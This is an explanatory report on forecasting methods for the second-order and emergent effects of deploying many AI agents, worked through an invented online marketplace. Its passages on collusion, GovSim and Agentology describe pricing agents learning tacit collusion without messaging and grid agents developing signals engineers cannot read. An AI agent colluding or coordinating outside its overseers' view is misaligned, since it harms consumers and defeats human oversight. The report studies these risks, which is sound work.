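# Methods for anticipating second-order consequences of deploying autonomous AI agents at scale

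## Indirect effects and why many AI agents produce them

An AI agent is a deployed AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little or no step-by-step human approval. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that by 2025 groups of such agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. As agents multiply, they interact more with each other. Developers mostly test them one at a time, which reveals little about how customers, competitors, regulators and other agents will respond. Management science, forecasting, social simulation and military planning have methods for anticipating such responses, some of them more than half a century old, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI agents.

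A first-order consequence is the direct effect of an action. A second-order consequence arises from how people, institutions or other agents respond to that effect. If a city widens a congested road, the first-order consequence is a quicker journey. In response, some people who used to take the train start driving, others move further out of town, and after a few years the road may be as slow as before. Forecasters look for such effects by repeatedly asking a question that *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) phrases as "If this occurs, then what happens next?" The first answers are first-order consequences, and asking the question again about each of them gives the second-order ones.

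Second-order consequences can be good or bad, and a single agent can cause them. Emergent risks are a narrower category of possible harms that arise from interaction among agents and do not appear when any one agent is tested alone. Hammond and colleagues mention an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such assistant is a small nuisance. If most diners had one, booking systems would show every restaurant as full when half the tables were empty. Restaurants would presumably introduce deposits and cancellation fees, which would apply to everyone, including people who book by telephone.

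### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes and recovered most of it almost as fast. Automated trading programs did much of the buying and selling, and no one who ran them wanted the result. Staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon nearly second by second. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces their summary.

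Traders were already nervous about European debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 in the afternoon, New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. It used a program that sold at 9% of the volume the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of the same size, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that did consider price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

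Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and avoid holding much at any moment. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them to return towards their usual level. In doing so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33% of the total. The selling program tied its pace to trading volume, so it sold faster, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and either amplifies or dampens the first change. Here the loop amplified the selling, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.

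With few outside buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The selling program continued until about 2:51, even as the price recovered rapidly.

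The fall spread to individual shares because traders who bought the cheap E-minis sold the matching shares at the same time. Many firms' systems were built to pause when prices moved too far, so they shut off. This was prudent for any one firm, but with so many gone at once, some shares had no real buyers left. Sell orders were filled at placeholder quotes, which dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. The pause across the whole E-mini market had helped end the crisis there, but the firms' separate pauses deepened the one in shares.

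Early coverage, such as *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (Rooney, 2010), put the mutual fund's program in the headline. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner said instead that "there was no one culprit". The trading records mostly support the commissioner. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examined over 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before, and classed the 16 most active middlemen as high-frequency traders. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, compared with the fund's order for 75,000. The statistical relation between their trading and price movements did not change significantly as prices fell, whereas that of slower middlemen did. The fastest programs behaved on the day of the crash roughly as they had all week, so watching one of them on 5 May would have given no warning.

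It is less clear how much the big sale itself pushed the price. Kirilenko and colleagues note that Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller never placed orders designed to trade immediately against standing offers to buy. But a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the sell orders were market orders, which do trade this way.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules in one line of business. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of more capable agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

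Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but take incompatible actions. Researchers demonstrated this by giving extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. One copy learned the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times (77.5%), while copies without the extra training failed twice. The size of the gap is not very surprising, because the researchers chose conventions that conflict, but the experiment shows that agents can fail to coordinate even when each correctly follows what it learned.

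Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to cover cases where agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Their example is GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a common pasture or the burden of limiting pollution. Piatti and colleagues, who built it, tested 15 models in 2024, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Today's models are far stronger, so that figure is out of date, but the problem may not be. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to fix much of the miscoordination between agents, but they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents grow more capable, because those problems come from the agents' incentives.

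Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. But the evidence comes from margins, and nobody observed an agreement. There may not have been one, since an algorithm can learn from trying different prices that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

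The survey lists seven risk factors behind these failures. One is network effects. When Hammond and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Another is destabilising dynamics, for which the Flash Crash is the standard example. In a 2011 case, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. A third is selection pressures, which determine which agents users keep and which they drop. The other four are unequal information, difficulty in making credible commitments, security vulnerabilities that arise when agents interact, and "emergent agency", meaning goals or abilities that exist only at the level of the group.

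### What AI agents add

People also miscoordinate and collude, and human traders caused crashes long before 2010. But AI agents differ from people and firms in ways that make these interaction effects larger or harder to detect.

Speed is the most obvious reason. Competition favours agents that act faster than their overseers, and when something goes wrong there may be no time for a person to step in. During the 2010 flash crash, the final plunge in E-mini S&P 500 futures took 15 seconds. An agent built on a language model is usually slower than a trading program, but a few thousand of them working in parallel will still act faster than any human supervisor can follow.

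Then there is copying. Training a leading model costs a great deal and duplicating it costs next to nothing, so a few underlying models may end up driving a vast number of agents that look independent. The result is correlated behaviour: agents making similar choices, and similar errors, at the same time. A standard piece of statistics shows why this matters. Let each of n agents make an error with variance σ², and let the correlation between any two agents' errors be ρ. The variance of their average error is then

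σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 10,000 agents make uncorrelated errors, their average error is typically 1% the size of a single agent's, because the mistakes nearly cancel. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 55%, and adding more agents hardly reduces it. Researchers can measure the correlation between real models. Hammond and colleagues point out that new developers have recently produced cheap, strong models, which could spread the risk. Similarity might even help in some cases, since an agent facing a near-copy of itself can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate. The same reasoning would make it easier to collude.

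Developers also replace their agents often. A new version can change the behaviour of thousands of deployed agents on the same day, so earlier tests may be a poor guide to how the current population behaves. Replacement can also favour some behaviours over others. If shopkeepers keep whichever pricing agent earns the best margin, they may end up with agents that have learned not to compete, without having asked for that. For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to control the timing of updates, or limit their size and frequency.

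Financial authorities have begun to treat these effects as present concerns. In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England wrote that recent incidents had again shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both singly and in "multi-agent dynamics". It added that advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers, which is how the copying problem appears in finance.

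### The case for looking early

David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) makes the classic argument for forecasting a technology's effects instead of waiting to see them, although waiting takes less effort and works well enough for many products. Collingridge's dilemma is that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), and that once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, by the time the harm is clear, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it and resist changes to it.

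A developer can swap an AI model overnight, but the arrangements around it are harder to change. For example, a retailer that has laid off its purchasing staff and rewritten its supply contracts for automated purchasing can't easily return to having people do the work, whichever version of the agent it runs.

Intuition does not help much with the knowledge half of the dilemma. Fröhling and colleagues review experiments in which people misjudged feedback and accumulation, gave too little weight to distant outcomes and neglected rare disasters. Four methods are meant to improve on intuition, and they are used for different questions.

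A system dynamics model describes a system as quantities that accumulate, such as unsold goods or customers' trust, and the rates at which they grow and shrink. It projects how those quantities will change over months or years if the feedback loops work as the modeller supposes. In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how much more or less likely each possible event on a list would make the others. The analysis uses these judgments to estimate which events tend to occur together and which one would affect the most others.

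In an agent-based simulation, a population of simulated actors interact, each following programmed rules or played by a language model. Planners can use it to predict the overall pattern that many individual choices will produce, including patterns that no actor intends. In a war game, people play the parties to an unfolding situation, and a red team tries to defeat the plan by any means it chooses. This helps planners find out what a clever opponent would try that they have not thought of.

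## Defining the system and listing possible effects

Before building a model or planning a war game, analysts have to write down the decision the exercise should inform, the boundary of the system, the time horizon, the people affected and the outcomes to measure. A forecast of "the effects of AI agents" in general would fit almost any outcome, so it can't help anyone choose between two courses of action.

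The worked examples from here on use one invented case, an online marketplace where people and AI agents make one million decisions a day about what to charge and what to buy. At launch, AI agents make 5% of these decisions (50,000 a day). Their share doubles every three months until it reaches 80% (800,000 a day) after one year, and then stays there.

The marketplace operator has to decide whether to let that share grow freely or hold it at 20% until there is evidence about what happens above that level. A two-year horizon suits this decision because growth takes a year and some responses, such as a small seller closing down, take longer. Those affected include buyers and sellers who use agents, those who don't, suppliers, couriers and the competition regulator. The operator could measure the gap between prices and the cost of supply, the share of orders that buyers cancel, the number of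 small sellers still trading, and the time it takes to correct a wrong price. It should start measuring before launch so that it has a baseline.

The operator could not settle the question with a pilot at 5%, because it would contain almost none of the interaction between agents that the operator is worried about. Suppose that agents make the same share of pricing decisions as of buying decisions, and that buyers and sellers meet at random. At launch, when that share is 5%, an agent buys at a price set by another agent in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of purchases. A year later, when the share is 80%, the figure is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The agents' share of decisions has grown 16-fold, but the share of purchases with an agent on both sides has grown 256-fold.

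### Where to draw the boundary

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a safety engineering method, advises engineers to include within the system boundary the parts that designers have some control over. This is sensible when the aim is to fix a design, but many of the people and firms whose responses cause second-order consequences are outside any designer's control.

The handbook describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The region depends on car ferries, and a parked car on a ferry moves with its engine off. The device disabled the rental cars on board, so nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An engineer who defined the system as the car alone would have concluded that the device worked.

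In the marketplace, a boundary around one pricing agent would include the agent, its instructions and its data. A test inside that boundary could show that the agent raises its owner's profit, but not that rivals will respond by buying the same agent, because the test treats rivals' prices as fixed. The operator therefore needs a wide boundary for listing effects and a narrower one for deciding what to change. The wide boundary should include anyone whose response could noticeably change a measured outcome within two years. This includes couriers, since late deliveries lead to cancelled orders, but probably not the tax office.

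### The Futures Wheel

The simplest way to list possible effects is the Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn described in 1972. Participants write the change in the middle of a sheet of paper, its direct effects in a ring around it and the effects of those effects in a second ring, then draw a line from each effect to its cause. According to Fröhling and colleagues, three rings are usually enough. In the last round, participants often ask what new risks and benefits arise for the subject in the middle, which keeps the chains relevant to it. Two rings for the marketplace might look like this.

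| Direct effects of AI agents setting prices and buying goods | Effects of those effects |
|---|---|
| Prices change every few minutes | Sellers who set prices by hand lose sales, and either adopt an agent or leave. Shoppers without an agent put off buying in case the price drops. |
| Buying agents compare every listing | Sellers write listings for agents to read, and people find them harder to follow. A one-cent difference sends most orders to one seller, who runs out of stock. |
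| Most sellers pick one of the two or three most profitable pricing agents | One faulty update misprices thousands of products on the same morning. Prices settle above the competitive level and the regulator investigates. |
| Sellers lay off their pricing staff | Few people remain who would notice a wrong price. The operator can no longer switch the agents off without halting trade. |

One of these chains leads back to the center of the wheel. When sellers who price by hand adopt agents, prices change even more often, and the remaining hand-pricers lose more sales. The rings aren't designed to show loops, so participants should draw an extra arrow and mark it. Estimating the loop's strength requires a system dynamics model. The wheel also gives every entry the same weight, so it doesn't show that a regulator's investigation matters more than a shopper's hesitation.

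### Language models as participants

People's knowledge limits the range of effects they can list on a wheel. Fröhling and colleagues tested whether language models could widen that range. They chose four AI products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy for children, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want an assisted death with providers. For each product, six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, filled in three rings. Each copy had a one-word attitude, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", and saw only its own earlier answers. The attitudes were included for balance, since over 90% of the third-ring entries in a pilot without them were risks.

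The researchers ran the process 30 times per product. An average run produced between 86 consequences (for the toy) and 110 (for the griefbot), leaving 27 to 47 distinct risks after the models removed benefits and duplicates. New ideas became rare after about 20 runs. For comparison, 84 people filled in their own wheels, and 36 of them could ask an AI for help. Without AI help, domain experts found 7 to 17 risks per product and laypeople found 14 to 20.

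Without knowing their source, 170 domain experts rated the risks the models had identified and classed 93% as systemic, meaning that they would affect markets or society at large. Seven senior specialists classed about 75% as systemic. Another 120 experts rated the risks that people had identified. Only 12% of the risks from one group working without AI help counted as systemic, but raters thought the risks people identified were more likely and more severe than the models'.

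The 93% score warrants some caution because the models' instructions for the third ring defined a systemic consequence, and the raters also saw a definition of systemic risk. The score therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions. The ratings also measure whether a risk sounds plausible, not whether it will happen.

The models listed no environmental risks and few technical ones. The specialists added 19 risks, many of them based on knowledge of how people live. For example, a child might tell the toy about abuse without any school or police officer ever hearing of it, and many children might grieve at once if a company discontinued a popular toy. GPT-4.1 mini is now an old model, but Fröhling and colleagues also tried GPT-5, which wrote about 50% more consequences per run and still listed almost no environmental ones. They suggest asking for each category of risk by name,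 which takes little effort and is worth doing with any model.

The experiment is also limited as a guide for the marketplace. All four products provide personal support to individual users, so it did not test whether models can foresee what agents will do to one another. The operator could still use models to list a wide range of effects, and ask sellers, shoppers and couriers for what the models leave out. The specialists liked having a list to react to instead of a blank page, but Fröhling and colleagues warn that ready-made suggestions can narrow people's thinking. It therefore seems safer to let people fill in a wheel before showing them the models' version.

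### Working backwards from losses

A Futures Wheel works outwards from the deployment, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, works backwards from outcomes that nobody wants. STPA rests on the idea that accidents often come from interactions between parts that all work as designed. In one of the handbook's cases, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as the test plan required. No component failed, but because an antenna was in the dummy's way, the software followed its rule for such cases and fired a better-positioned missile, which was live. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says that a loss can likewise occur in AI systems when every part of a control loop operates properly.

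In the first of STPA's four steps, stakeholders name the losses they cannot accept, and analysts name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard because it will lead to a loss if the wind, which engineers can't control, is blowing towards a city. For the marketplace, one loss is that small sellers go out of business, and one hazard is that prices stay far below the cost of supply. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for advanced AI, and one of its constraints is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

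In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom, with instructions running down and feedback running up. In the marketplace, the operator sets rules for sellers, sellers give goals to their pricing agents, and the agents set prices. Sales figures and complaints travel back up. Even a rough drawing can expose a problem, such as an operator that sees every price but not which model set it. That operator cannot tell whether ten thousand prices were decided independently or all came from the same model making the same decision.

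In the third step, the analyst asks how each instruction in the diagram could cause a hazard. An instruction can do so in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it would do harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. Leveson and Thomas call these unsafe control actions. Here is the row for one instruction, the operator's order to pause automated pricing in a product category.

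| Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does not pause pricing while agents undercut each other to below cost. | The operator pauses pricing while suppliers' costs are jumping, so sellers must sell at a loss. | The operator pauses pricing only after buying agents have placed thousands of orders at the wrong prices. | The operator ends the pause before sellers have corrected their agents' data, and prices fall again. |

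Every entry needs a controller, a type of error, an instruction, a context and a link to a hazard. The context matters most because it determines whether a pause helps or harms sellers. It should describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. Analysts cover mistaken beliefs in the fourth step, when they write loss scenarios that explain why the unsafe action might happen. For example, the operator's dashboard might average prices over an hour, so a ten-minute collapse never shows up.

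According to the handbook, in every comparison made, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the handbook, are the method's leading advocates, so their account is not neutral. They also describe the four types of unsafe action as provably complete. That completeness applies only to the ways a listed instruction can go wrong, and the analysis leaves out any controller the analyst forgot to draw.

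The lists also get long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Language models can do some of this work, and *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at going through a checklist of this kind. But they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and found, among other hazards, that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with a system's description, and that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

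### Mapping how agents connect

STPA fits best where someone controls the whole system. In a market, each seller controls its own price, but nobody controls the general price level, and much of the influence is between participants at the same level. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute, introduces Agentology, a method for diagramming such systems. It helps analysts map structural risks, which come from how the parts connect rather than from a fault in any one part.

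Agentology has two kinds of diagram. A structure diagram shows who is connected to whom, with different symbols for predictable software, probabilistic software and people. Different lines stand for passing on information, communicating, and coordinating through a change in the shared environment. The last of these matters most for the marketplace, where two pricing agents may never exchange a message but constantly read each other's listed prices. A process diagram shows what happens in what order, with individual behaviour at the bottom, collective behaviour above it and dashed arrows for feedback. The analyst looks for feedback loops that contain only amplifying links.

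Darius and colleagues drew two scenarios this way. The first has AI agents throughout an electricity network, from home batteries to cross-border trading. In one pattern, trading agents read an optimistic forecast for renewable energy and buy. Other agents see the price rise and buy too, the trade press reports the rise, and the first agents read the reports. The example is a little odd, because more wind power should make electricity cheaper, but the loop would work with any signal that traders took as a reason to buy. In a second pattern, rival bidding algorithms learn to match each other's price increases. Darius and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a simulation of electric-car charging by Paudel and Das, in which learning algorithms reached a moderate level of tacit collusion. In a third, agents that follow trends, agents that bet against them and agents that manipulate both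 keep the market swinging unpredictably. The longest chain begins with agents that develop their own signals to balance the grid. Engineers cannot read the signals, an attacker learns to fake them, and coordination fails, causing a blackout. Published research supports the separate steps, but the study gives no example of the whole sequence happening.

The other scenario is about welfare benefits. Most of its steps have some precedent in SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. A government agent labels an applicant "high risk", and other departments receive the label without the data behind it. Their own agents rely on similar data and produce the same label, and each treats the match as confirmation. Officials check the applicant's neighbourhood more often, find more infractions and so check it even more often. Some people stop applying for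 benefits, and the system interprets the drop in applications as lower need, which leads to smaller budgets. The result is a social scoring system that nobody designed. Darius and colleagues know of no interacting AI agents in welfare administration yet, and they present this as a plausible future rather than a prediction.

From the scenarios and a literature review they compiled 17 risks in seven categories. The table applies each category to the marketplace.

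| Category (number of risks) | What goes wrong | A marketplace version |
|---|---|---|
| Communication (3) | Agents exchange too little, overreact, or signal in ways nobody understands | An agent takes a rival's typing error for a price war |
| Start-up (1) | An early error spreads and sticks | A false fraud warning follows a new seller for months |
| Limit (4) | The system settles into a harmful pattern | Buying agents all converge on the same few suppliers |
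| Exit (1) | Participants lose trust and leave | Buyers move to a rival site and small sellers lose their income |
| Coalition-building (3) | Groups form at the expense of others | Pricing agents keep prices high without exchanging a message |
| Resource management (2) | Agents exhaust a shared resource or divide it unfairly | Buying agents take every same-day delivery slot |
| Complexification (3) | Simple problems combine into unpredictable ones | A price war, a stock shortage and a delivery backlog feed each other |

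This works better as a checklist than as a theory. Darius and colleagues say that it does not cover every domain, and that their notation has rules for drawing diagrams but no formal meaning, so a computer cannot simulate them. Some entries are also very broad, such as "lack of system-level safety", which describes nearly every emergent risk. The exit category is a useful addition because it is easy to fill in a whole Futures Wheel while assuming that everyone stays.

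### Pruning the list

Together, these methods can produce several hundred entries for the marketplace, which is too many to model. Merging duplicates is the first step in shortening the list. For further cuts, the criteria used by Fröhling and colleagues' specialists are a good starting point. The specialists rejected risks that would apply to any AI product, that the technology would not plausibly cause, that were too vague to mean anything, that affected individuals rather than society, or that looked more like benefits.

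Two of these reasons need care. Second-order consequences have long causal chains, so they often look as if something else caused them. Harm to individuals can also add up, as when a thousand sellers leave the marketplace and prices change for everyone. Three of the specialists rated the same griefbot risks, and the share they considered systemic ranged from 53% to 78%. It is therefore better to have several people prune separately, and to keep any entry for which at least one of them can state every link in the chain. A vague entry needs rewriting before anyone deletes it.

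Each remaining entry should lead to one of the outcomes the operator has chosen to measure. If an important entry doesn't, the list of outcomes is probably incomplete. Leveson and Thomas give similar advice about unsafe control actions that match no hazard. They also keep an unsafe action on the list when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail. Entries that seem unlikely should also stay at this stage, because cross-impact analysis deals with probabilities later. The worst reason to delete an entry is that the operator has no control over the people who would respond. Doing so would narrow the system boundary again and repeat the mistake of the rental company, which had no control over the ferries either. The operator should keep a record of deleted entries and the reasons for deleting them, in case new evidence supports restoring one.

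For the marketplace, four chains of effects might remain. Sellers adopt agents because their rivals have, which makes pricing by hand less and less viable. Many sellers depend on the same few pricing agents, which make the same mistake at the same time. Agents learn that undercutting doesn't pay, and prices settle above the competitive level. Buyers stop trusting the prices and leave, so small sellers lose their customers.

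## System dynamics models

A system dynamics model turns each arrow on a Futures Wheel into an equation and runs the equations forward in time to estimate whether a loop will matter within two years. Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the field around 1960. Modellers have since studied systems ranging from a beer supply chain to the world economy. They have been more successful at explaining why a system overshoots than at predicting when it will.

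### Building a model

The modeller starts with a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each arrow has a sign. A plus sign means that the cause and effect move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. A reinforcing loop, which has an even number of minus signs (or none), amplifies an initial change. A balancing loop, which has an odd number, dampens it.

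In the hand-pricers' loop on the marketplace's Futures Wheel, more agents lead to more frequent price changes (plus), which reduce hand-pricers' sales (minus), and lower sales lead to more adoption (minus). The loop is reinforcing because it has an even number of minus signs. A balancing loop, which has an odd number, runs through the operator's staff. When unchecked errors pile up, the operator hires more reviewers (plus), who check more errors a day (plus), which shrinks the pile (minus).

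To work out the strength and speed of each loop, the modeller separates stocks from flows. Stocks are quantities that accumulate, such as unchecked errors, and flows are the rates at which stocks grow and shrink. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* compares the resulting picture to the plan of an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. Stocks matter because they cause delays. An operator can decide today to double its review team, but the number of trained reviewers will change only as fast as it can recruit and train people.

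Next, the modeller writes an equation for each flow and estimates the parameters. Some come from records, such as the average time it takes to train a reviewer. Others have no natural unit. *From challenges to opportunities* (Ðula, Berberena and colleagues, 2024) models how office workers come to rely on automated agents, and puts workers' emotional response to the agents on a scale from zero to one. Leaving such quantities out would amount to assuming that they have no effect.

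A computer then calculates every flow from the current stocks, uses the flows to work out the stocks a short time step later, and repeats. Ðula and colleagues added one feedback loop at a time and ran the model after each addition. This makes it easier to see which loop causes a strange result. Once the model behaves sensibly and roughly matches any past data, the modeller can test policies by changing one decision rule and running the model again.

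### The review backlog

Suppose that one agent decision in 1,000 in the marketplace is anomalous, such as a price with a missing digit, and that a person has to review it. As the agents' share grows, anomalies rise from 50 a day to 800 in 12 months. The operator starts with enough reviewers for exactly 50 a day and keeps hiring to match the current inflow. Recruitment and training take time, so review capacity follows the inflow with a delay of six months:

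dC/dt = (I − C)/6

Here C is the number of anomalies the team can review in a day, I is the number that arrive in a day, and t is time in months. If the inflow jumped and then stayed constant, capacity would close about 63% of the gap in the first six months.

But the inflow keeps growing. It doubles every three months, so I = 50e^(gt), where g = ln 2/3, or about 0.231 a month. Suppose that capacity eventually grows at the same rate as the inflow and stays at a constant fraction k of it, so that C = kI. Then dC/dt = gkI, and substituting this into the first equation gives

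gkI = (I − kI)/6, and therefore k = 1/(1 + 6g).

With these numbers, 6g is about 1.386 and k is about 0.42. The team settles at 42% of the capacity it needs, however many people it has already hired, because the fraction depends only on the growth rate and the delay. The operator starts with full coverage, and that advantage fades over time:

C = kI + 50(1 − k)e^(−t/6)

At month 12 the first term is about 335 and the second about 4, so the team can review about 339 anomalies a day. That is almost seven times as many as a year earlier, but 800 arrive every day.

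The backlog B is the stock of anomalies nobody has reviewed. With 30-day months, it grows at 30(I − C) a month. The first equation says that I − C equals 6 × dC/dt, so there is no need for a computer here:

B = 30 × 6 × (C − 50) = 180 × 289 ≈ 52,000

That is more than half of the roughly 97,000 anomalies that arrive during the year. Even if no more arrived, the team would need five months to clear them.

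If the agents' share of decisions doubled every 12 months instead of every three, g would be ln 2/12 and the team would settle at about 74% of the capacity it needs. After a year, it could review 76 of the 100 anomalies arriving each day, and the backlog would be about 4,700. Once the agents' share stops growing, though, capacity gradually catches up with the inflow of 800 a day, and the backlog approaches 180 × (800 − 50) = 135,000 regardless of how fast the share grew. Slower growth only gives the operator more time to notice the problem and change its hiring rule.

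The rule needs changing because it has the operator handle only as many anomalies as arrive, so the backlog never shrinks. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) makes the general point that a decision rule that ignores the gap between a stock's actual and desired levels "fails to control the stock at all".

The operator can use the model to compare remedies. Each row below changes one thing from the first row. In the last row, the operator hires enough staff to handle the current inflow and clear the existing backlog in six months.

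| Policy | Reviews a day, month 12 | Backlog, month 12 | Backlog, month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share grows freely, six-month hiring delay | 339 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| Share doubles every 12 months | 76 | 4,700 | 18,000 |
| Operator holds the share at 20% | 161 | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| Three-month hiring delay | 473 | 38,000 | 67,000 |
| Operator also hires to clear the backlog | 430 | 44,000 | 35,000 |

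Holding the agents' share at 20%, which is the decision the operator faces, cuts the backlog at two years by almost 80%. Some backlog remains because the hiring rule is still faulty. Hiring to clear the backlog eventually removes it, but the backlog first peaks at about 67,000 in month 16. The team's capacity grows to about 1,000 reviews a day by month 24, and the team clears the backlog around month 31. It is then still larger than the inflow requires, so some reviewers have nothing to do. In this model, this overstaffing occurs whenever the operator tries to clear the backlog in less than 24 months, which is four times the hiring delay.

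The comparison between policies is more reliable than the figures. If the true anomaly rate were one in 2,000 and the operator began with half as many reviewers, every number in the table would halve, but the ranking would stay the same.

### The beer game

Even a competent manager may not see such a backlog coming and hire early. Sterman tested how well people handle a similar problem using the Beer Distribution Game, a role-playing exercise that MIT had developed to teach management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill orders from the player below them in the chain and order more beer from the player above, and deliveries take several weeks. A case in storage costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. The team with the lowest total cost wins the money that everyone has put in. Players may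 not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees customer demand.

Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on. An ideal team would raise its orders a little above eight for a while and then settle at eight.

The real teams' orders grew as they passed up the chain, and the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases around week 20. Backlogs were largest between weeks 20 and 25, when their peaks averaged 35 cases. Then the delayed beer arrived, and peak inventories averaged 40 cases. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simulated team that had no better information and followed a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

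To find out why, Sterman fitted this rule to each player's decisions:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Orders cannot fall below zero. The parameter α measures how strongly a player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β was 1, but the players' average was 0.34. Only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares overlooking these orders to a hungry diner ordering another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't come. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

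Sterman kept only 11 of 48 games because the players' records in the rest contained errors. The remaining players were presumably more careful than average, so excluding the others probably didn't exaggerate the problem. Knowing more about demand doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told all players how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes of instability, but the swings still grew along the chain.

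The fitted rule also shows what this kind of model does well, since it captured the cause of the swings much better than the size of any one player's costs. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. When Sterman simulated whole games with it, the teams' overall pattern of costs was about right, but the simulated costs explained only 40% of the variation in individual players' costs.

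In the marketplace, reviewers in training correspond to the beer on order. A manager who checks the backlog every week but forgets the trainees will keep hiring, and may have far too many reviewers a year later. The model above leaves out this mistake because it treats recruitment as a smooth delay. A better version would track trainees as a separate stock and could test what happens if managers count only a third of them.

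### The Limits to Growth

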